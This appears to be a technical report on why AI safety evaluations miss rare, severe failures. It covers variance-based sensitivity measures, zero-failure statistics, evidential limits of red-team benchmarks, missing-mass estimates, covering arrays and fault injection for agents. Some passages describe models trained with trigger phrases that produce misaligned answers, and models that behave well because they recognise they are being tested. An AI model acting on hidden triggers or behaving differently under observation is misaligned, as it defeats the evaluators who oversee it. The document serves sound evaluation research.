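Here X₋ᵢ means all the factors except factor i. The fraction is the share of the variance an analyst could explain without knowing factor i, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that depends on factor i in any way.

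Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, set out these indices for phenomena in which the same inputs always give the same output, which isn't true of language models. If an analyst applied the total-effect formula directly to single runs of the fictitious agent, the agent's own randomness would count towards every factor, and a completely irrelevant one would get an index of 99%. It makes more sense to let Y be the agent's failure *probability* under given circumstances. The variance of that probability divides up as follows:

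| Source | Share of the variance in failure probability |
|---|---|
| Each circumstance alone (first-order index) | 0.24% |
| Each interaction between two circumstances | 4.5% |
| The interaction of all three | 85.7% |
| Everything involving a given circumstance (total-effect index) | 95.0% |

An analyst who computed only first-order indices would dismiss all three circumstances, although the total-effect indices show that each is essential. (The total-effect indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the three-way interaction.) Estimating them requires knowing the failure probability when all three circumstances hold, which takes many triggered runs.

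Sobol indices also no longer divide the variance into separate parts when the factors depend on each other, for example if long sessions make timeouts more likely. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) instead uses Shapley effects, which come from game theory. An analyst adds the factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much more of the variance each factor explains when it is added. The results are never negative and always add up to 100%. In the fictitious example, each circumstance would get a third.

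Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that Shapley effects don't distinguish interaction from dependence and can assign a positive share to a factor that has no effect on the output. For instance, if long sessions tended to happen at night, Shapley effects might attribute some of the agent's failures to the time of day.

### Measures designed for rare failures

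Engineers who study floods, aircraft and nuclear plants have developed sensitivity measures specifically for failures. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that standard methods mostly describe the central part of the output's distribution, whereas reliability-oriented methods describe a risk, typically the probability that the output crosses a dangerous threshold. Raguet and Marrel distinguish target sensitivity analysis, which identifies the factors that influence whether a failure occurs, from conditional sensitivity analysis, which identifies the factors that matter once it has occurred, such as those that make a flood worse after the river has overflowed.

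The usual target measure replaces the output with an indicator, which is 1 when the failure occurs and 0 otherwise, and computes Sobol indices for the indicator:

$$S_i^{\text{target}} = \frac{V\big(E[\mathbf{1}_F \mid X_i]\big)}{p_F(1-p_F)}$$

F is the failure and p_F is its probability. If F means a *severe* failure of the fictitious agent, the trigger's share of the variance rises from 0.8% to 80%, as it did with cost weighting, but the evaluators don't have to quantify the harm. They only have to mark severe failures separately from ordinary ones. The first-order index of each circumstance is still only 0.19%, so they would still need to look at interactions.

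An older method picks out the three circumstances more easily. Spear and Hornberger proposed it in 1980 for environmental models, as Raguet and Marrel recount. The analyst divides the runs into those with the failure and those without, then compares how each factor is distributed in the two groups. All three circumstances are present in every severe failure of the fictitious agent, while each is present in about 5% of the other runs. That gap of about 95 percentage points is hard to overlook, even with only a handful of severe failures. Spear and Hornberger pointed out that the method has trouble with interactions. Here it would show that the severe failures share three circumstances, but not whether all three are necessary.

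Two further approaches suit particular questions:

- *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) changes how often the input values occur and measures the effect on the failure probability. For the fictitious agent, doubling the frequency of long sessions would double the rate of severe failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. This is helpful to a company that expects its customers to start using longer sessions.
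- Other researchers measure how factors affect a high quantile of the output, such as the cost that only 1 run in 1,000 exceeds. Raguet and Marrel find such measures hard to estimate and less straightforward to interpret. The choice of quantile also matters a great deal. The fictitious agent's severe failures occur in 1 run in 10,000, so an analysis of the worst 1 in 1,000 would still report a cost of 1 unit.

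All these measures need examples of the failure, and ordinary sampling takes many runs to collect them. Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb is that estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. For the fictitious agent's severe failures that is a million runs, and dividing the probability among factors is harder still. The 2012 paper used 600,000 points on a test function with four inputs and a failure probability of about 1.4%. The total-effect indices were stable, but some of the small first-order indices remained imprecise. The agent's severe failures are 140 times rarer than the failures in that test. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) also found that estimates from ordinary sampling become more variable as the failure probability falls.

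Engineers therefore usually search for failures first, using sampling methods designed to produce more of them, and then reuse those failures for the sensitivity analysis. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) reports that this second step requires almost no additional computation, and that sensitivity methods not designed for rare events usually perform worse on them. AI evaluators could adopt the second step almost unchanged. The search is harder to adopt because engineers normally know the probability distribution of their inputs, and nobody has such a distribution for everything users might ask a coding agent to do.

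### Models of typical variation

The statistical model can also hide a trigger that the data contain. Messing's framework makes three formal assumptions: repetitions and prompt variants are exchangeable, meaning that any one could stand in for any other; effects add up, with interactions between at most two factors; and the random effects are independent with an average of zero. The framework also models the error terms with normal distributions.

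These assumptions suit a pipeline in which many small influences push the score up or down. But the fictitious agent has two regimes, an ordinary one in which it fails 1% of the time and a rare one in which it fails 80% of the time. According to the table of Sobol shares above, a model with only two-way interactions could capture at most about 14% of the variance in the agent's failure probability. The rest would go into the error term.

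The normal distribution fits costs particularly poorly. The cost of a run has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 10, so a severe failure, at 1,000 units, lies 100 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a cost that high would practically never occur, but the agent fails this severely once in 10,000 runs.

Messing has evidence that the assumptions work for their intended purpose. Three-way interactions, such as the one between item, temperature and judge, were statistically significant but too small to matter. In simulations, four violations of the assumptions each biased the results by at most 9%. The fictitious agent is consistent with this evidence, because an analyst who left its trigger out of the model would misstate the variance of single pass-or-fail results by only about 1%. Checking the variance estimates would therefore not reveal the omission.

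Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that missing a rare trigger isn't a failure, because the methods are designed to estimate a mean score and its uncertainty. A variance share suits that purpose because it measures how much a factor shifts the expected score. Messing notes that whether the items cover what they should is a separate question of validity, which requires outside data.

This reply is right about the methods, and it limits what a reader may conclude from them. A score that barely changes when we vary the pipeline supports a claim about the average, but it is little evidence that the agent is unlikely to cause serious harm, which is mainly what someone deciding whether to release the agent needs to know. The reply is also weaker when the reported mean is an expected cost, because the trigger then determines most of the mean.

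A different model would help only if the data included triggered runs. A mixture model, for example, assumes that each run comes from one of two regimes and estimates how common each one is. Without triggered runs, the data are equally consistent with a second regime that occurs once in 8,000 runs, one that occurs once in 80,000, and no second regime at all.

### Experiments with planted triggers

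The most direct way to test whether sensitivity analyses miss rare triggers would be to plant one in a model and have analysts who don't know about it run a standard analysis. No published study appears to have done this, so the claim rests on calculations like the ones above and on related experiments.

The closest experiments show that a model can behave well in almost every conversation but badly when a particular phrase appears. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that give harmful answers after training on data containing a trigger. With one trigger, an instruction to answer only inside certain tags, 21.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 0.2% without any trigger.

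The exact wording of the trigger mattered little. The researchers trained another model with a trigger phrase about something that looks like a duck, and it gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time. When the phrase said "quacks" instead, the rate was 23.8%, and with "probably" it was 15.0%. An evaluator who started from a prompt about ducks would therefore keep seeing the problem after rewording it, but rewording ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reveal it unless a new version mentioned a duck.

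These experiments tested models, not sensitivity analyses, but their numbers can be used in this section's formulas. If users included the instruction about tags in 1 of 8,000 conversations, and the misalignment rate without it were 0.2%, a test of 1,000 conversations would again have an 88% chance of missing the trigger. In a test large enough to include the trigger at its natural rate, it would account for about 0.3% of the variance, even though it makes a misaligned answer about 100 times more likely.

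## What does a test without failures show?

A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none of the fictitious agent's severe failures. The evaluators would then have a clean result for severe failures, meaning they observed none, though the same runs would include about ten ordinary failures. A clean result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but for a rare failure that limit is often far above the true rate. The limit also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and many AI evaluations don't meet those conditions.

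### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, an evaluator can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

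The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. The rule works well even for small samples. With 20 cases, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with the exact limit of 14%.

After 1,000 runs without a severe failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, thirty times the fictitious agent's true rate of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, the expected loss from severe failures would be 3 units per run instead of 0.1. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a severe failure, which this agent would rarely achieve.

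Surgeons have the same problem when they report operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a patient losing a limb or dying from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000. The limit was higher where surgeons had operated on fewer patients, so a higher limit doesn't mean that they were more dangerous. Likewise, if two AI models are both tested without failures, the one with the lower limit may simply have had the longer test.

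It is also hard to show that something new is safer than what it replaces. In an example by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of tests with 1,000 runs would be clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% is a different quantity, and calculating it requires a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the test. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) tried several priors on the contrast agent. One had a mean equal to the old agent's risk and gave a 95% chance that the new agent was at most five times as risky.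 With this prior, the 95% limit after 167 clean cases was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Priors that statisticians choose because they seem neutral gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

When a test finds no cases of a rare failure, the interpretation depends on the failure rate assumed beforehand. For a new AI model, the previous version's failure rate is an obvious starting assumption, but a risky one if the new model has new tools or abilities.

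The upper limit is also too pessimistic to use as a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) instead. For 1,000 runs without a failure, this gives 1 in 2,500, which is still four times the fictitious agent's true rate. They also warn that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several upper limits, for example by multiplying the limits for three safeguards that would all have to fail.

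Using a high estimate isn't always the cautious choice either. Winkler and Smith became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% if they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, a company that assumed too high a false-alarm rate for a monitor watching its agents would underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

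### The evidential ceiling

Evaluators usually want to know whether a clean result is strong enough to justify a decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures its strength by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model's harm rate is elevated, at p_u. Under the other it is acceptable, at p_s = r·p_u, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

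$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 1 means the test barely changes the odds. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

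If an evaluator wants to reduce the odds to at most a fraction τ of what they were, the required number of clean runs is

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs τ = 0.01. The table gives the resulting sample sizes for r = ½. The row on false certification uses a different criterion, the probability that a model with the given harm rate produces a clean result.

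| Effect of a clean result | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. If the budget allows at most N_max runs, no clean result can meet the standard τ once the harm rate is below

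$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With 100,000 runs and the modest aim of halving the odds, this boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

Kaur then compared eight evaluation suites with these requirements. For harms at a rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the probability of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. (Kaur's first version gave 298, which leaves the probability at 5.004%.) At 0.1%, a model would have a 59% chance of a clean result on a suite the size of AdvBench. At 0.01%, the chance would be 81% even on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items and would need to be 14 times as large to bring false certification below 5%. To reduce the odds tenfold at a rate of 0.001%, AdvBench would need almost 900 times as many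 prompts, close to the thousandfold shortfall that Kaur cites for rare harms.

The audit is mainly about the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test. A result without failures on either would give little evidence of how often a model does harm.

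The paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Its algebra is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can recompute the sample sizes from the formulas. The inputs are more debatable. Changing r from one half to zero, which makes the alternative a model that never does the harm, only halves the boundary. The budget has a larger effect. At $100 per run, 100,000 agent runs would cost $10 million, but short prompts with an automatic judge are far cheaper, and a million of them would lower the boundary to a tenth.

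Kaur compares the strength of a clean result on 520 prompts with that of a single harmful output, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a higher and a lower harm rate. If the higher rate is 1%, it predicts about five harmful outputs, so both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result is 1.4 times as strong. If the higher rate is 0.1%, a single harmful output counts against the model and is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result. At 0.01%, it is 26 times as strong. A reproducible harmful output also proves that the model can produce it, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

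Better tests can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Kaur considers a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. To know which kind of campaign they have, evaluators need to try it on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the success rate from such a check. Evaluators can also learn more from a small test by using a model's riskiest queries to extrapolate.

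### Tests that differ from real use

The calculations so far apply to runs drawn from the same distribution as the test. If real use follows a different distribution, a test without failures may set no limit on the failure rate after release.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets this triggering condition on nearly every trip. Srivastava also mentions models that behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. The trigger for such a model is real use, which is never part of a test that the model recognises.

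Reanalysing the data can't repair this, and Srivastava proves how large the resulting error must be. If a harmful model and a safe one differ only on triggered inputs, a test without such inputs gives the same results for both. Any estimate of risk is then wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the difference between their true risks. Allowing for the chance that the test does include a triggered input, the average error for at least one of the models is no smaller than

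$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})^m$$

Here ε is the trigger rate in real use, ε_test is the share of test inputs that are triggered, m is the number of test runs, and L is the extra harm in a triggered run on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test environment has no timeouts, ε_test is zero for the fictitious agent. The last factor is then 1 for any m, so more runs don't reduce the minimum error.

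We can partly measure how far benchmarks differ from real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. However, the queries came from ordinary conversations, while both benchmarks imitate people trying to cause harm, so the benchmark prompts could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

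### Runs that share a session

Even a test that closely resembles real use can mislead if many of its runs share the same circumstances. Suppose evaluators make 10,000 runs in five sessions of 2,000 runs each, and an episodic condition holds in 2% of sessions. The probability that they miss it is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

If each run had its own independent 2% chance, the probability of missing the condition 10,000 times would be practically zero.

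If the agent fails whenever the condition holds, it fails in 2% of real runs. An evaluator who counted 10,000 clean runs as independent would use the rule of three and report a seemingly precise upper limit of 0.03%, which is 67 times too low. Counting the five clean sessions instead gives an exact 95% upper limit of 45% for the share of sessions with the condition. This limit is high despite the 10,000 runs because they came from only five sessions.

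Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to groups of similar prompts. If each group has m members and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, m is 2,000. If every run in a session had the same outcome, ρ would be 1 and the 10,000 runs would give an effective sample of only five. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about 50. The formula is an approximation based on variances, so Kaur recommends calculating the final limit with a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between groups. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since every outcome is the same, so they need to estimate it from ordinary failures or from earlier tests.

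Repeated attempts at the same task are correlated in the same way. For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. For one of the four, Kaur recounts, about half the sampled responses were harmful. The report doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so a reader can estimate the share of problematic prompts but not how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

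Published zeros are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result per developer. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks that the model could try up to 30 times, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's difficulty. None of these is a count of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a sample size could also include some failures, because four failures in 1,000 runs round to 0%.

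Evaluators should therefore spread their runs over many sessions. If a condition holds in 2% of sessions, they need 149 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering it, and a total of 10,000 runs allows about 67 runs in each. The sessions should also be as long as those of real users, because the fictitious agent's trigger would not occur in short ones.

Spreading the sessions over several dates matters for the same reason. If evaluators run all 149 sessions on one afternoon, the sessions share the same software release and roughly the same traffic, so the test has a sample size of one for a fault that affects 2% of days. Evaluators who can test on only a few dates could at least choose dates before and after major updates, and record the date of each run.

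### Estimating what a test has not seen

The rule of three sets an upper limit on the rate of one kind of failure, or of all failures together. Evaluators may also want to know how much of real use consists of conditions that their test never included. The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of event that have not yet appeared in the test. The number of kinds that appeared exactly once can help estimate it, because if many kinds appeared only once, there are probably many more that didn't appear at all.

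I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953. It came out of a collaboration with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n runs, then

$$\text{estimated missing mass} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why this works, suppose that kind j has probability p_j. It adds p_j to the missing mass only if all n runs miss it, so the expected missing mass is the first sum below. The second sum is the expected value of f₁/n:

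$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The two are almost equal. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

For the fictitious agent, the kinds could be the eight combinations of its three circumstances. A test of 1,000 runs might look like this:

| Combination | Expected runs | Runs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of the circumstances | 857 | 860 |
| Tool timeout only | 45 | 47 |
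| Long session only | 45 | 44 |
| Exposed credentials only | 45 | 43 |
| Timeout and long session | 2.4 | 3 |
| Timeout and credentials | 2.4 | 2 |
| Long session and credentials | 2.4 | 1 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0 |

One combination appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 1 in 1,000. The true figure is 1 in 8,000, the probability of the one combination that never appeared. If the combination in the second-to-last row had appeared twice, the estimate would have been zero. Good-Turing estimates are multiples of 1/n, where n is the number of runs, so a test of 1,000 runs can't measure a missing mass of 1 in 8,000.

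Guarantees for the estimate are looser still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to facts in training data, quotes one by McAllester and Ortiz. With n independent samples and a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the method guarantees an error of at most 16 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below 1 in 10,000 would take about 2.6 billion runs. Typical errors are much smaller because the guarantee covers every possible distribution, but the method guarantees little about very rare conditions.

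Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, in which a program receives many random or slightly altered inputs until something breaks. Marcel Böhme developed the connection in 2018, as *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) notes. The method suits fuzzing because inputs take little effort to produce and a tool can record which parts of the program each one reaches. Testers can treat each new path through the program as a new kind. When the share of paths seen only once falls, they can infer that more fuzzing of the same sort is unlikely to find much.

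*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* adapts the idea to failures of AI systems. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that testers choose the sample size in advance. In practice, a team may check the results every day and stop when they look good enough, which can make an ordinary limit too optimistic. The paper develops a limit on the missing mass that remains valid no matter when the team stops. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from conditions with no examples to conditions with too few. The three pairs of circumstances in the table above would probably also count as blind spots, because one to three runs are too few to measure a failure rate.

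All these methods depend on how evaluators define a kind. Suppose the fictitious agent's evaluators hadn't recorded whether credentials were exposed. The eight combinations would become four, each seen at least three times, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. If they instead treated every differently worded prompt as a new kind, the estimate could be close to 100%. A milder version of this problem affects *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the estimate on samples from language models. It groups the samples by form, so paraphrases count as separate kinds and raise the estimate. The paper therefore treats its figures as upper limits.

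The method is also of little use when a test has no failures. If the only recorded kinds are "success" and the various types of failure, and all 1,000 runs succeed, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The rule of three is more informative in that case because it gives a limit of 0.3%.

The missing mass also doesn't depend on how severe the failures are. Suppose conditions that the test never included make up 0.1% of real use, and the agent always fails under them. They add 0.001 units of expected harm per run if each failure does 1 unit of harm, and 1 unit per run if each failure does 1,000 units. An evaluator can't tell these two cases apart without running the agent under the missing conditions.

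## How can known rare conditions be built into the tests?

Evaluators who suspect that a tool timeout, a long session and exposed credentials are dangerous together can make the tool time out, start the agent late in a long session and put credentials in its working folder, rather than wait about 24,000 ordinary runs for the combination to occur. A rare condition that testers set on purpose is called a forced condition. The fictitious agent fails in 80% of triggered runs, so one forced run has a 20% chance of missing the failure, and three independent forced runs have a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of all missing it.

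Forcing a rare condition in a test shows how often an agent fails under that condition, but not how often the condition occurs. Evaluators need both numbers to estimate the risk, and the second is usually harder to get.

Evaluators first list candidate conditions, turn them into factors with a few levels each, and choose which combinations to test. They then force those combinations to occur, repeat each run several times, and weight the results by how often the conditions occur naturally.

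### From suspicions to factors

Rare conditions to test can come from hazard analysis, incident reports and deployment logs. In a hazard analysis, engineers ask how each part of a system could go wrong and what harm would follow. For a coding agent, the parts include its tools, its session history, the files it can read and its permissions.

Tests can also include problems taken from incident reports. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected reports from 1,774 public software projects that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model sorted 57,240 discussion threads, of which about 14,800 described failures. In 70% of these, the tool returned an error message. In 13%, it returned a wrong answer in a valid format, and in 8% it never responded.

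The researchers also sorted failures by how long they last. Permanent failures recur on every call until fixed, transient ones clear up by themselves, and intermittent ones come and go in bursts. Permanent and intermittent failures are both episodic conditions. Among the reports that Iannillo and colleagues turned into a test profile, 91.3% described permanent failures and only 0.75% transient ones. They warn that these are shares of reports, not failure rates in operation, because people mostly report persistent problems that they can reproduce.

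Deployment logs can fill this gap if they record the relevant circumstances. They include timeouts that nobody complained about, and they show which circumstances tend to occur together. But logs that don't record whether credentials were in the working folder can't help with that part of the fictitious agent's trigger.

Each condition then becomes a factor with levels. The tool's response might be normal, late, missing, or wrong but plausible, and the fault might last for one call or the whole session. Testers have to guess some of the levels. If an agent becomes unreliable after 200 turns and the testers define a "long" session as 50 turns, they will conclude that session length doesn't matter.

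### Covering arrays

Testing every combination of ten two-level factors would take at least 1,024 agent runs. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any t factors at least once. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives an example with ten on/off settings in a word processor, such as bold and underline. Thirteen tests are enough to include all eight on/off combinations of any three settings.

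So few tests are enough because each one does a lot of work. As NIST (2016) sets out in a slide presentation, there are

$$\binom{10}{3} \times 2^3 = 120 \times 8 = 960$$

three-way combinations. One test fixes all ten settings, so it covers 120 of them at once. Without any overlap, eight tests would be enough, and the array with 13 comes fairly close. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors and v the number of levels of each. Adding factors is therefore cheap, but adding levels or raising t is expensive. Random testing is less efficient. For ten factors with four levels, NIST needs 151 designed tests to cover all three-way combinations, while random selection needs over 900.

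With t = 2, four tests can cover every pair of levels for the fictitious agent's three circumstances: one with none of the circumstances and three with exactly two of them. None of these tests includes the trigger. An array with t = 3 must include it, even if the testers add seven irrelevant factors.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, published in 2004, looked at how many factors software failures have needed in practice. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

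| Software | Evidence | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 329 error reports | one in 67% of failures, at most two in 93%, at most three in 98% |
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | at most two in 97%, never more than four |
| Web browser and web server | bug databases | one or two in over 70%, never more than six |

NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the pattern has held in thousands of failure reports since, with all or nearly all failures involving at most six variables. This is good evidence for testing three-way combinations of conventional software, and four- to six-way combinations when a failure would be serious, but it is weaker evidence about agents. The counts include only failures that someone noticed and described in enough detail. For medical devices, the other 233 of the 342 recalls lacked the necessary information, and failures that need an unusual combination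 may be harder to describe. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as an agent's does. For example, a timeout might be dangerous only after the agent has read the credentials, in which case the tests must include order as a factor too.

Some combinations are impossible, such as exposed credentials for an agent that can't read files. Deleting the tests that contain them could leave other combinations untested, because each test covers several. Tools for generating arrays let testers declare the impossible combinations in advance and generate an array that excludes them.

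Testers can check what share of the possible combinations of circumstances an existing benchmark covers, as NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* proposes. For the fictitious agent's three circumstances, a normal run plus runs that each change one circumstance cover 75% of the two-way combinations and 50% of the three-way ones.

Conventional software usually gives the same result each time, so one run per test is enough. An agent may succeed by luck, and the number of repetitions depends on how likely the failure is once the condition holds:

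| Failure probability under the condition | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Running all 13 tests three times makes 39 runs, with at least a 99.2% chance that the fictitious agent fails severely at least once. If the testers drew 39 runs from real use instead, they would have a 0.5% chance of including even one triggered run. The 99.2% figure assumes that the other seven settings don't interfere. In the Claude Code case from the first section, unrelated experiments helped to mask the bug, and an irrelevant setting in an array could also mask a failure.

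After a failure, the testers still have to find out which settings caused it. Changing one factor at a time works well for this if they start from the failing combination instead of a normal run. Removing any one of the three circumstances lowers the fictitious agent's failure rate from 80% to 1%, while removing anything else makes no difference.

### Fault injection for agents

Testers can force many conditions with a fault injector, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It passes most calls through, but it can delay a response, replace it with an error or alter its content. Testers can change an interface in much the same way, for example by renaming a tool's parameters. To force a long session, they can restore a saved one and give the agent a new task in it.

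In the broadest study, Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The published paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models. The researchers ran each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. In separate conditions, they injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, changed the names and data formats in the tool interfaces, and rephrased the instructions in five ways. They scored fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1.

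Most models scored close to 1 for faults and for changed interfaces. Many of them had more trouble with rephrased instructions, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. These results are reassuring about single faults, but the fictitious agent would also score close to 1, because a timeout alone does it no harm. If the testers forced a timeout in 20% of runs and left the other two circumstances at their natural rates, the trigger would occur in 1 of 2,000 runs instead of 1 of 8,000, which is still far too rare for a test of this size.

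The researchers' safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A high-severity violation therefore counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, while the fictitious agent's severe failures are 1,000 times as harmful as its ordinary ones. But the researchers keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare, severe failures.

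Iannillo and colleagues found much larger effects from faults. They tested two open-weight models in three harnesses on 25 tasks, with three repetitions, for a total of 1,350 runs. When they drew faults from their incident profile, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with about 120 billion parameters handled the faults no better than the one with 20 billion.

The two studies differ in models, tasks and scoring, so they don't contradict each other. Much of the gap is probably due to how long the faults last. An agent can retry after a brief fault, but if a tool it needs stays broken for the rest of the session, even a perfect agent may be unable to finish the task. A low score then doesn't necessarily mean that the agent behaved badly, since it may have stopped and told the user, which is what most users would want.

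In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Without those runs, the average score fell by 67% instead of 60%. Testers should record whether a forced condition took effect, or they may count an agent as robust to a condition it never faced.

Comparisons also depend on how the injector applies its fault rate. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the rate to each step, so longer tasks are more likely to contain a fault. At a rate of 10% per step, a task with two steps has a 19% chance of at least one fault and a task with ten steps has a 65% chance. An agent may therefore do worse on long tasks only because they contain more faults.

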